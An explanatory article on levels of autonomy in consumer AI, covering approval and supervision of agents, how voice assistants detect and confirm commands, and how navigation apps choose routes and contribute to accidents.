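# Autonomy levels in consumer AI: assistants, and systems that act without human approval

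## What is the difference between an assistant and a system that acts without approval?

Autonomy levels describe how much a machine decides and does without a person's involvement. The best-known set covers driving automation, and others cover trains, medical devices and AI software. Consumer products span the whole range. A chatbot that recommends a restaurant leaves the booking to its user, while a robotaxi changes lanes and an automated insulin pump adjusts doses without anyone approving each change.

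AI systems differ in who chooses the steps and in whether a person approves each action. People often mix up these two distinctions when they describe a range from "assistants" to "autonomous" systems. An assistant informs, advises, or carries out a specific command the user has just given. An agent is an AI system with tools that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal the user has set. Approval is a person's agreement to one specific action before it happens. An agent may ask for approval before every step, while a spam filter, which is hardly an agent, acts without asking anyone. When someone tells a voice assistant to switch off the lamp, the command already gives approval, so the assistant only needs to confirm it if it may have misheard.

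The line between an assistant and an agent is blurry. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, found no consensus on what an agent is, only the common features of planning, deciding and acting over several steps with some independence. The AI company Anthropic needed a definition its researchers could use for counting, so its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent. Each use of a tool is a tool call, in which a language model requests that the surrounding software run an operation, such as a search, a message or a payment. By this definition, a chatbot that looks up one web page is arguably an agent, although few of its users would call it one.

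"Automation" is an older and broader term than "autonomy". The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out, so a washing machine counts. Autonomy is the degree to which an automated system decides and acts without a person.

When a system moves from advising to acting, it fails in a different way. According to *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, flawed advice can make a person's decision worse, but the person still has to carry that decision out. Once the system executes steps itself, its failures are unwanted actions.

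### Four chances to control an action

A person can control a machine's action at four moments. They can set a rule in advance, such as a spending limit or a list of allowed shops. They can also approve or refuse the action just before it happens, interrupt it while it is happening, or undo it afterwards as far as possible.

A standing permission is agreement given once, in advance, to a whole class of actions. Supervision means watching a system while it acts, with the power to interrupt or take over. When a system acts without approval, no one approves the action just before it happens. The owner may still have written the rules, may be watching, and may be able to reverse the result, or none of these may be true. Knowing only that a system acts without approval is therefore not enough to judge how much control anyone has.

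A click that looks like approval of one action can give standing permission for many, and users may not notice the difference. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. Permission to edit files lasts for that session, but permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command. As a partial remedy, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval if a later command resembles a permitted one but looks riskier.

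Much of the literature instead describes the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and points out that agents which ask for approval also turn their users into overseers. The clearest early definitions come from the weapons debate. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a robot with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot does both by itself, but an operator can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) applies the same scheme to software, where a person either approves every consequential action, monitors the agent and steps in on exceptions, or leaves it alone apart from occasional guidance.

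Writers do not agree on the terms. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" only for systems where the AI makes most decisions and involves people selectively, and "AI in the loop" for systems where the person keeps the final say. A reader who sees "human in the loop" in a product description therefore cannot tell how often the human will be involved.

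*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by causal role rather than position. With a human in the loop, the process produces no decision without that person's contribution, while with a human on the loop, it runs by default and the person can prevent or change the outcome. A mandatory sign-off therefore puts a human in the loop, however routine it has become. Supervision puts a human on the loop, and *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes the supervisor as intervening on their own judgment, not at the system's request. The ability to intervene is worth little if nobody is in a position to use it, which is why Human Rights Watch counted weapons with very limited supervision as out of the loop.

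Baum and Laux also allow for control in advance, which they treat as a form of being on the loop, and for periodic review afterwards. Someone who reads last week's log can change how the system behaves next week, but the decisions in the log have already taken effect. Whether they can be undone depends more on the action than on the reviewer.

Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions while supervising it more actively. Anthropic examined use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so more than 40% of the time. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. That seems plausible, though not every interruption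 is a safety check. Users made 17% of them because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

### One purchase, five arrangements

A user might tell a shopping system to "get these headphones if they fall below $80". The same software could handle this instruction in five ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who acts | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the price | The shopper | The shopper | A wasted minute, or a missed bargain |
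| Fills the basket | The shopper, looking at an item the system picked | The system prepares the order; the shopper pays | A moment to empty the basket, or about $80 if the shopper pays without noticing |
| Asks before paying | The system proposes; the shopper agrees or refuses | The system pays after a yes | Nothing if the shopper catches it; otherwise a return, or about $80 if the shop refuses returns |
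| Pays and allows an hour to cancel | The system, unless the shopper objects | The system | A cancellation within the hour; after that, the same as any wrong purchase |
| Pays under a standing rule | The shopper wrote the rule; the system judges that an offer fits it | The system | A return or about $80, and again each time the rule misfires |

Suppose the price of a pair of headphones drops while the shopper is asleep. If the system asks before paying, it doesn't buy them. If it pays and allows an hour to cancel, the purchase goes through unless the shopper wakes in time to stop it. Both systems give the shopper a chance to refuse, but they treat silence in opposite ways. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) places approval and a limited time to veto on neighbouring steps of its ten-level scale. Baum and Laux object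 that this overlooks a difference in kind between needing a person's approval to act and letting the person stop an action. Their objection seems right for consumers. Asking what happens if the person does nothing is also a quick way to classify a product whose marketing is vague.

The one-hour cancellation window is hard to classify because its effect depends on when the shop ships the order. If the shop holds the order for the hour, the shopper can stop it before it takes full effect, although the money may already have left the account. If the shop ships at once, the shopper can only undo the purchase by returning it.

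The instruction also leaves questions open, such as whether $80 includes delivery and whether a refurbished pair or an unknown seller is acceptable. When the system only reports a price, the shopper answers these questions while looking at the offer. Standing permission to buy lets the system interpret the instruction as well as make the payment. A shopper who set no limit on quantity may own two pairs after the next sale.

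### Capability is a different matter

All five arrangements could run on identical software. Setting a system that can pay to report prices only doesn't reduce its capability, which is how well it can do the task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent operates without its user. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weak one may run alone on a narrow, simple job, such as calculations in the background of another program. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an employee who could do a task alone but must still ask a manager first.

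Anthropic's data on Claude Code show the gap in practice between an assistant and a system that acts without approval. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across new model releases, whereas one would expect a jump at each release if capability alone drove it. Anthropic concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also notes that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product changes may all have contributed to the increase.

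Zheng and colleagues treat a system's capability as the upper limit on its autonomy, so an organisation may permit less autonomy than the system could handle, but never more. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a further constraint, the system's reach, meaning the information and tools available to it. People have fewer chances to correct errors as autonomy increases, so a designer who wants reliable results has to narrow the system's reach. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run unattended because it cannot alter official records. If the same agent were given authority to file contracts, the case for letting it run unattended would be weaker, even though its autonomy and capability had not changed.

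### One product, several answers

A single autonomy grade for a whole product is usually misleading because the user's control can vary by function. Parasuraman and colleagues framed the designer's question as which functions to automate and to what extent. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can at most adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand, if the maker and the law allow it.

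An office software agent's autonomy can also vary by task. In a case IMDA reports, the company Dayos runs one agent for all its internal IT requests. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked confirms it, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as faulty connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

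### What a mistake costs

Dayos sorted its tickets by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. None of these criteria is a degree of autonomy. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action and the effort of rolling it back, whoever authorised it. A payment is harder to undo than a change to a draft, even if the payer approved it first.

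IMDA's risk table separates autonomy from irreversibility. More autonomy makes a system less predictable and so raises the likelihood of an error, while irreversibility raises the damage if an error happens. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it cannot recall an e-mail it sent to an outsider. Zheng and colleagues give a starker comparison, in which a programmer can revert a code change but nobody can revert a control command in a chemical plant. Stakes are a separate factor because an irreversible mistake may be trivial, such as buying the wrong non-refundable $5 phone case.

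Most agent actions appear easy to reverse. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications from single tool calls by one company's customers, and almost half the calls were for software engineering, so the figures may not apply to shopping or banking. Of the workflows in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, 36% included human approval, mostly where an action was destructive, financial, external or affected a live system. Designers of coding tools, at least, seem to require approval mainly for steps that are hard to reverse.

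### Machines that never asked

Software acted without approval long before AI agents existed. A spam filter, for example, moves messages out of the inbox without its owner's approval, because getting approval for each one would mean showing the owner the spam. The owner can still mark a sender as safe or recover a message from the spam folder. The filter's mistakes usually do little harm, but they can be serious if, for example, a job offer sits in the spam folder for a month.

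People accept automatic emergency braking even though the stakes are high and a sudden stop can't be undone. They accept it because the function is narrow and a request for approval would arrive after the crash. But the need for speed does not always make automatic action acceptable. Human Rights Watch described defence systems that respond automatically to incoming munitions as precursors of the weapons it wanted banned. Buying the headphones, by contrast, can nearly always wait for approval, at the risk of losing a discount.

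## How do people control a voice assistant?

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken commands, usually through a phone, a watch or a smart speaker. The command counts as approval, so a person's control depends mainly on whether the software does what they meant. Suppose someone says "Alexa, turn off the heating." The request can fail at any step: the speaker has to detect the wake word ("Alexa"), software has to turn the rest into text and work out what it means, and a command has to reach the thermostat.

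### From the wake word to the thermostat

A smart speaker constantly analyses nearby sound for its wake word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered a first-generation Amazon Echo to find out how it detects the word. A small program on the speaker gives each sound a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be the wake word. Above 0.57, the speaker lights up and starts sending audio to Amazon's servers. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it registers a near miss and sends no audio. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or in a call. If the score is too low, a command such as "turn off the heating" has no effect and the user has to repeat it.

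Amazon's servers then check for the wake word again with a more powerful recogniser, and stop the recording within a second or two if they don't find it. By then the Echo has uploaded at least that much audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. The Echo's light shows when it is uploading audio. Schönherr and colleagues found the light reliable on every speaker they tested except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload near misses without lighting up.

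The servers also transcribe the command, and a single wrong word can change its meaning. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a German-language smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people, which confused "Tassen" (cups) with "Tasten" (buttons). Users can repeat or spell out a word, but the software may get the correction wrong too. In one conversation in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), clarifying questions cut a system's word error rate from 41% to 2.4%. In another, the system still produced "Zoe" after the user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O".

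Even a perfectly transcribed request can be ambiguous. "The heating" could mean one radiator or the whole house, and "off" could mean for an hour or until autumn. Older assistants match the text to one function from a fixed list, then fill in details such as the room and the time. The smartwatch assistant had 18 functions. For 6–7% of requests, its best match fell below a confidence threshold, so it gave a generic reply and took no action. A confident but wrong match is worse, because the assistant acts on it and the user may not notice until the room gets cold.

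Finally, the assistant sends the command to the thermostat. This step can fail if the thermostat is offline or its name is too similar to another device's. On the Echo, the program that detects the wake word also recognises "stop", which interrupts the current request. Saying "stop" doesn't help once the heating is off, but the user can turn it back on by voice, in an app or at the dial. If the owner is away on a freezing night, nobody may notice that the heating is off until a pipe bursts.

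### When should an assistant ask first?

An assistant can check its understanding before it acts. With explicit confirmation, it asks "Shall I turn off all the heating?" and waits for a yes. With implicit confirmation, it announces "Turning off all the heating" and goes ahead unless the user objects. It can also act without confirming. Only explicit confirmation is full approval, because the heating stays on if nobody answers.

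Implicit confirmation is older than smart speakers. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a telephone line for railway information that confirmed what it had heard as part of its next question. A caller who had asked for trains to Milan might hear, "What time do you want to leave for Milan?" This avoided a separate confirmation question when the system had heard correctly. If it had misheard the city, the caller could say so instead of giving a time, so the software had to handle either response.

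Designers choose between these options by weighing the likelihood of a mistake against its cost. As an invented example, suppose an explicit question costs the user 10 cents' worth of time and patience and catches every mistake, while an announcement costs 2 cents and catches four mistakes out of five. If *p* is the probability that the assistant has misunderstood and *C* is the cost of the mistake in cents, the expected cost is *pC* without confirmation, 2 + 0.2*pC* with an announcement, and 10 with a question. When *p* is 5%, the expected costs are as follows.

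| Command | Cost of a mistake | Just act | Announce | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a lamp | 20 cents | 1 cent | 2.2 cents | 10 cents |
| Turn off the heating | $4 | 20 cents | 6 cents | 10 cents |
| Order headphones | $20 in postage and trouble | $1 | 22 cents | 10 cents |

The assistant should therefore switch off the lamp without comment, announce the change to the heating, and ask before ordering the headphones. With these numbers, acting silently costs least when *pC* is below 2.5 cents, and asking costs least when *pC* is above 40 cents. The choice also depends on sound quality. If a noisy kitchen raises the chance of a misunderstanding to 20%, announcing the heating change costs 18 cents on average, so the assistant should ask first.

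The calculation assumes that people listen to the question. Someone who hears it every night may say yes automatically, and an announcement is useless if nobody is in the room. It also assumes that the assistant can estimate *p*, which is difficult if the software only measures how well it recognised the words. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) points out that television dialogue can wake an assistant and produce a clean, sensible transcript, which the assistant then acts on. The software's confidence in the words may be almost total even though nobody was talking to it. Quartet, an experimental system described in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013), deals with this by estimating uncertainty at several levels, including whether the speech was meant for the system.

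### How often do assistants activate by accident?

For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to seven smart speakers. They ran the shows twice in the US and twice in the UK, filmed the speakers' lights to detect activations, and used the subtitles to exclude moments when a character said the wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. This replaced the team's preliminary estimate of 1.5 to 19 a day, which still circulates.

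The worst speaker in the US tests, an Invoke running Microsoft's Cortana, activated accidentally at 54 different points in the shows. Most accidental activations were short, but on some devices a tenth of them lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to record part of a private conversation. Most recurred in a quarter or fewer of the repeat tests, so an owner would struggle to learn which words to avoid.

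Schönherr and colleagues played 13 days of English-language audio to 11 smart speakers and found that the number of false triggers varied widely between wake words. "Alexa" had 100, Cortana's wake words had 198, and "Hey Siri" had 9. The sounds that caused false triggers were often similar to the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". The choice of wake word probably explains part of the difference. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) gives the example that "Anne" would be a worse wake word than "Anastasia" because "Anne" sounds like "and".

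A second check on the company's servers can stop an accidental activation before the assistant acts on it. For many of the wake words, this check rejected about half of the false triggers, and Microsoft's servers rejected all but 8 of 197. When the servers rejected a trigger, they had still received a second or two of the household's audio, but the assistant didn't answer or carry out a command. Both studies tested speakers sold around 2020 and placed close to a constant source of speech, so their rates don't measure how often a current speaker misfires in an ordinary home.

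Newer studies use recordings from real users, though they don't measure an hourly rate. The smartwatch that Schneider and colleagues studied has no wake word. Its microphone opens when the wearer touches the screen or when the assistant starts a conversation, such as to remind them to drink. The researchers collected 3,030 different utterances that the assistant couldn't match to a function. About 71% were unintended, often fragments of background speech, and another 24% were clear requests for something the assistant could do. Asking the user to repeat the request is therefore the wrong response to most of these failures, because the user hadn't made one.

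Filtering out unintended speech also removes some genuine commands. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, the classifier that best balanced the two errors recognised 90% of the genuine requests among these failures, so it would have silently dropped one in ten.

Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung tried to improve this trade-off by learning from users' reactions. If someone says "stop" or ignores the reply, the system treats the activation as a probable mistake. If someone repeats a command that the system has just blocked, it treats the blocking as the mistake. At one setting, this raised the share of unintended activations that the system blocked from 25% to 41%, so most still got through. The share of genuine commands that it wrongly blocked in difficult audio fell from 11% to 6.5%. The system had learned from some of the test cases, so the real gain may be smaller.

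### Codes, switches and logs

Sometimes an assistant recognises a command correctly but takes it from the wrong person. In January 2017, a six-year-old in Dallas made the news after she asked her family's Echo for a doll's house and biscuits, and Amazon delivered both. Better speech recognition would not have prevented the order. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the story on air, viewers complained that their own Echos had tried to order doll's houses.

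Amazon's customers can require a spoken code before Alexa buys anything, or turn off voice purchasing altogether. Voice-controlled locks and alarms often require a PIN to unlock the door or disarm the alarm, but not to lock or arm it, because a stranger can do far more harm by unlocking or disarming. However, anyone in the room can overhear a spoken code.

Recognising the user's voice is weak protection, though it seems more convenient. According to Schönherr and colleagues, voice profiles helped assistants give each person the right calendar or playlist, but did not stop strangers from waking the smart speaker. A similar voice or a recording could fool them. They are better suited to keeping information private within a household. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, household managers can restrict searches of the home's camera history to recognised voices.

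Amazon tries to stop broadcasts from activating its Echo speakers. It keeps acoustic fingerprints of advertisements so that an Echo can recognise and ignore them. If many Echos respond to the same live programme at once, Amazon's servers send them a command to stop.

Most smart speakers have a switch that turns the microphone off, which prevents accidental activations but also stops the speaker from hearing commands. Google offers a less drastic option, a sensitivity setting for "Hey Google". A lower setting should cause fewer accidental activations but make people repeat commands more often.

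Activity logs let people check afterwards what a voice assistant recorded. Alexa users can review and delete recordings, including those from what Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* calls "false wakes", and Google keeps a similar record in Home History. A log can show that the heating went off because of a line in a film. Deleting the recording protects the household's privacy but doesn't reverse the action. The logs that Dubois and colleagues checked were almost complete. They filmed four accidental activations that were missing from the logs, and for three of them found signs that the speaker had sent audio.

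### Acting without a spoken command

People can also use routines to give an assistant standing permission to act without a spoken command whenever a condition is met. For example, a routine can turn off the heating at 11 p.m. or when a sensor detects an open window. The condition can also depend on what a camera detects, as in the Gemini for Home update covered in Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. Such a routine relies on the camera software recognising the scene correctly, and there may be nobody at home to stop it if the software makes a mistake.

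Some features guess what a household wants from its habits. With Hunches, which Amazon introduced in 2018, Alexa can offer to switch off a light that is on when it is usually off. In 2021 Amazon added an option to let Alexa act on such guesses without asking. This works well as long as the household keeps to its habits, but Alexa may switch off a lamp that a guest is using to read late at night.

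People used to create routines by choosing triggers and actions from menus. Now they can describe what they want. Alexa+ creates smart home routines by voice, according to Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+*, and Apple offers a similar feature in Shortcuts, its automation app. This is easier, but a misunderstood routine repeats the mistake each time it runs. If an assistant mishears a one-time command to "turn off the heating at eleven", the house is cold for one evening, but the same error in a routine may leave it cold every evening until someone remembers the routine and corrects it. So it makes sense for an assistant to read a new routine back and ask for confirmation, even if it would carry out the same command once without asking.

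### Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri AI

The three best-known voice assistants now use large language models, which generate text and can interpret freely worded requests. Google's *Gemini for Home* describes the company's earlier home assistant as "a transactional tool", built for short commands. The new assistants keep track of a conversation and can handle several requests at once. For example, a September update enabled Gemini for Home to handle "Turn off the lights and stop the music" (Android Authority, 2026).

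Language models also change how an assistant fails. An assistant with a fixed list of functions rejects any request it can't match to one of them. A language model can find a plausible meaning in almost any sentence, so "it's too warm in here" might turn off the heating, start a fan or produce a remark about the weather. The user has to repeat fewer commands but is less able to predict what the assistant will do. Asking the user whenever the request is unclear would largely solve this, but Schneider and colleagues cite research in which language models often assumed an intention without saying so, or asked questions too general to help.

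The new assistants can also do more outside the home. Amazon (2025) launched Alexa+ with connections to services such as Uber Eats and OpenTable. Alexa+ can buy tickets, request rides and reserve tables. The company providing the service sends a confirmation email after the purchase or booking is made, so a customer who spots a mistake has to cancel with that company. On Amazon's own site, Alexa+ can fill the basket on a recurring schedule and leave the checkout to the customer, but customers can also let it buy automatically at a target price.

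Gemini for Home controls devices, plays music, sets timers, and creates and edits calendar events and lists. When a household switches to it, everyone in the home gets access at once, and nobody can switch the home back to the old Google Assistant. Google also offers Continued Conversation, which keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer. People can then ask a follow-up question without saying "Hey Google", but the assistant may also treat a remark to someone else in the room as a command.

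Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June as an entirely new version of Siri. It can use the user's messages, e-mails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and act across apps. It can draft an e-mail, edit and share photos, or split a restaurant bill through Apple's payment service. Users can review past conversations in a separate Siri app. The new Siri arrived with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 as a beta with a waiting list, as reported in iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27, but there’s a catch*. It is not yet available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, which Apple blames on the EU's Digital Markets Act.

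It is harder to find out when these assistants ask for approval before acting. Google's help page gives commands such as "Add a dentist appointment to my calendar for next Monday at 2 PM", but doesn't mention a confirmation step. Apple's announcement leaves open whether Siri AI shows the user the chosen photos and the recipient before it shares them. The missing detail matters more for the photos, because sharing them is harder to undo than adding a calendar entry.

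## Who decides when a navigation app gives directions?

A navigation app is an assistant, since the driver sets the destination, drives the car and can ignore every instruction. But the app makes some choices without being asked, such as what counts as the best route, which alternatives to show and when to suggest a new route. Most drivers see only the resulting line on the map.

### How an app picks a route

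A map app stores the road network as a graph, a set of road segments joined at junctions. In *DuETA* (2022), a paper on travel-time prediction at the Chinese service Baidu Maps, a route is a sequence of these segments, usually hundreds. Each segment has a weight, most often the predicted time to drive it, and a route's weight is the sum of its segments' weights.

There are far too many possible routes to check one by one. The textbook method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outwards from the starting point. For each junction it reaches, it records the lowest total found so far, in travel time or another measure, and it always continues from the unfinished junction with the lowest total. When that junction is the destination, the search can stop, because every other unfinished path already has a total at least as high. Map companies use faster variants that work out part of the answer in advance.

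The quality of the route depends on how well the app predicts travel times. It has to estimate how busy a segment will be when the driver gets there, perhaps half an hour from now. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that makes these predictions from the structure of the road network. After Google deployed it, poor arrival estimates fell by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney, compared with the previous system.

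Suppose a driver can take any of three roads to the airport. The table gives the predicted time for each in minutes.

| Road | Before a crash | After a crash on the motorway | After other drivers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 24 | 33 | 33 |
| Ring road | 27 | 27 | 32 |
| Village road | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| **Recommended** | Motorway | Ring road | Village road |

A crash on the motorway adds nine minutes to the journey, so the app recommends the ring road. If enough drivers follow that advice, the ring road slows by five minutes, and the app starts sending people through a village to save them one minute.

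For a driver already on the way, only the remaining travel time matters. A driver who is four minutes along the motorway when the crash happens has 29 minutes left on that road. If leaving at the next exit and joining the ring road takes 26 minutes, switching saves three. The app can either change the route unless the driver objects or keep the old route until the driver accepts the new one. A driver in heavy traffic is quite likely to neither object nor accept, in which case the app's default determines which route the driver follows.

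### What counts as the best route?

The fastest route is the best one only if the driver cares about nothing but time. Suppose the motorway has a $4 toll and the driver values an hour at $20. The toll is then equivalent to 12 minutes of driving. Adding it brings the motorway to 36 minutes even before the crash, so the ring road was already the better choice. Map apps commonly let people avoid tolls or motorways, but the driver has to find the setting. Few people would think to look for a setting that stops the app from sending them through a village to save a minute.

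The options on the screen also influence which route drivers choose. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow* (2019) describes a web survey in which drivers considered speed more than any other factor. Yet when asked to pick a route home from work on a prototype navigation screen, 49.1% chose the most fuel-efficient one. They weren't driving at the time, but their answers suggest that many drivers would accept a slower route if the app showed them a reason to.

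Google Maps now partly explains its route suggestions. According to The Shortcut's *Google Maps just got the 'biggest navigation upgrade in over a decade'*, the app began showing drivers the trade-offs between routes in a March 2026 update, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll. Drivers can then disagree with the app's priorities without having to guess them.

Because so many people use the same app, one wrong entry can redirect a whole road's traffic. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. Loupia reported in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (2026) that drivers diverted onto a single-track country road and people in three Perthshire villages could not get out. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) described days of major traffic problems. Drivers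 were free to ignore the app and stay on the A9, though few could have known it was open. That freedom did not protect the villagers, who had no say in the drivers' route.

A navigation app can strongly influence a driver's route without counting as driving automation, because the standard definition of the driving task doesn't include choosing the route.

### Accidents and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking and judging for oneself. Psychologists who studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. Following directions past a "road closed" sign is an error of commission. A lorry driver who fails to watch for low bridges because the app hasn't mentioned any makes an error of omission.

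The largest collection of evidence on navigation accidents comes from newspapers. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) searched a news database for English-language stories published since 2010 about serious incidents involving navigation devices or apps. After removing opinion columns and duplicates, they had 158 incidents, which two researchers classified by type, severity and cause.

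The incidents killed 52 people in total; 28% were fatal, and another 15% caused serious injuries. Crashes made up 57% of the incidents, while 20% left people stranded, often on dirt roads in bad weather. More than half of the crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a national sample of US crashes. The vehicle typically hit a wall or guardrail on a road that was too narrow, or a bridge that was too low.

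Among the roughly 120 incidents with enough detail to identify a technical cause, 53% involved missing or wrong map data about a road, such as its surface, its width or the clearance under a bridge. The map showed the road but not that a saloon car or a tall lorry couldn't use it. Errors in locating the vehicle, which annoy people in everyday use, did not appear as a cause.

It is harder to tell how many of these drivers showed automation bias. One woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." That looks like an error of commission. Another driver was approaching a motorway ramp beside a railway line at night when his device told him to turn right. He turned onto the tracks and jumped out before a train destroyed the car ten kilometres later. The instruction was ambiguous, and in the dark he had little to check it against, at least at first.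 Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, some of which involved drivers zooming the map or using other extra features. Those deaths count as harm from navigation apps, but they aren't evidence that people trust the directions too much.

Among incidents where the reports showed whether the driver was local, 78% involved someone from outside the area. These drivers have less local knowledge to check the app against, but they also use navigation more, so the figure doesn't show that they face a higher risk per trip. The study has no count of safe trips, and newspapers tend to favour fatal accidents. The study also leaves out everyone who received a bad instruction and ignored it.

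Lin and colleagues cite a laboratory simulation in which navigation aids seemed to impair people's memory of their surroundings and their sense of direction. This could make errors harder to catch, since people who don't know roughly where they are will struggle to notice that the app is wrong. The study did not measure automation bias. An experiment could measure it directly by giving drivers a wrong instruction and comparing them with drivers who had only a map and road signs.

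Lin and colleagues want apps to do more than tell drivers to pay attention at the start of every trip, because people tend to ignore blanket warnings. They suggest that routing should account for the weather and the type of vehicle. If the satellite position keeps drifting away from the road on the map, the app could ask the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a road. Drivers are more likely to answer such a question carefully because it is rare and specific.

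### Two bridges

Philip Paxson drowned in September 2022 when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. According to his family's lawsuit, he was following Google Maps home from a children's party at night, through a neighbourhood he didn't know. The family sued Google for negligence a year later, Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The court filing includes e-mails from a resident who had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to warn that the app was sending drivers over the bridge. Google confirmed that November that it was reviewing her suggestion, but the family claims Google did nothing more. A spokesperson expressed sympathy and told Schoenbaum the company was reviewing the lawsuit. No ruling or settlement appears to have been made public.

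In November 2024, three men on their way to a wedding died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga river. Relatives said the men had been following Google Maps. A police officer quoted in The Week's *UP 3 killed as car falls into Ramganga river from under-construction bridge* (2024) said that floods had destroyed the front of the bridge earlier that year, that the navigation data still showed it as usable, and that the site had no barriers or warning signs. Police opened a case against four public-works engineers and a Google Maps official. The Deccan Herald reported that the official was unnamed, while ETV Bharat identified the accused as the regional manager. Google removed the route four days after the accident. The case has no publicly reported outcome.

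Neither accident is a clear example of automation bias. The Indian police mentioned high speed, but also said that nothing at the site warned the driver. Being free to ignore an app is little help to someone who can't see that the bridge is gone. In both cases, other people were better placed to prevent the deaths, by blocking the road or correcting the map.

### Do drivers follow by habit?

Some would object that the driver's control is only formal. An app may give dozens of instructions on one trip, and someone who has followed a thousand good ones has little reason to examine the next. Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them, is similar. In November 2023, drivers returning from Las Vegas followed a shortcut suggested by Google Maps onto a dirt track in the Mojave Desert, as Pujol recounts in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*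 (2026). Google apologised, but in the summer of 2026 a sheriff in Arizona was again warning people about the app.

One argument that drivers still decide is that they often override their apps. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow* cites a study of naturalistic video in which drivers departed from the recommended route, and lists reasons such as overcomplicated routes, needless instructions, map errors and bad timing. Other researchers have used GPS tracks to show that people often don't take the optimal route, but they didn't know whether the drivers were using a navigation system, so their findings don't show that drivers rejected its recommendations.

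These studies show that drivers sometimes override the app's directions, but they don't measure how often drivers comply. Measuring that would require records of both the recommended route and the route driven for the same trips, which the map companies are most likely to have. Even a high compliance rate would be ambiguous, because following good advice is usually sensible. It would be more useful to know how often drivers reject bad advice. They probably do so more often in areas they know well, which would give them the most control on roads where they need the app least.

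### Can the new AI features act?

Google added a chatbot, Ask Maps, to Google Maps in March 2026, starting in the US and India. It uses Gemini language models to answer requests such as finding a vegetarian restaurant halfway between two places, with a table for four at seven. The user picks from the suggestions and can then book a table, save the place, share it or start navigation, as Shrivastava explained in *Gemini in Google Maps now lets you ask complex questions* (2026). Booking takes a single tap, according to Jacobs in *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"*. The launch version could therefore help make bookings as well as suggest places, but the user approved each booking by tapping.

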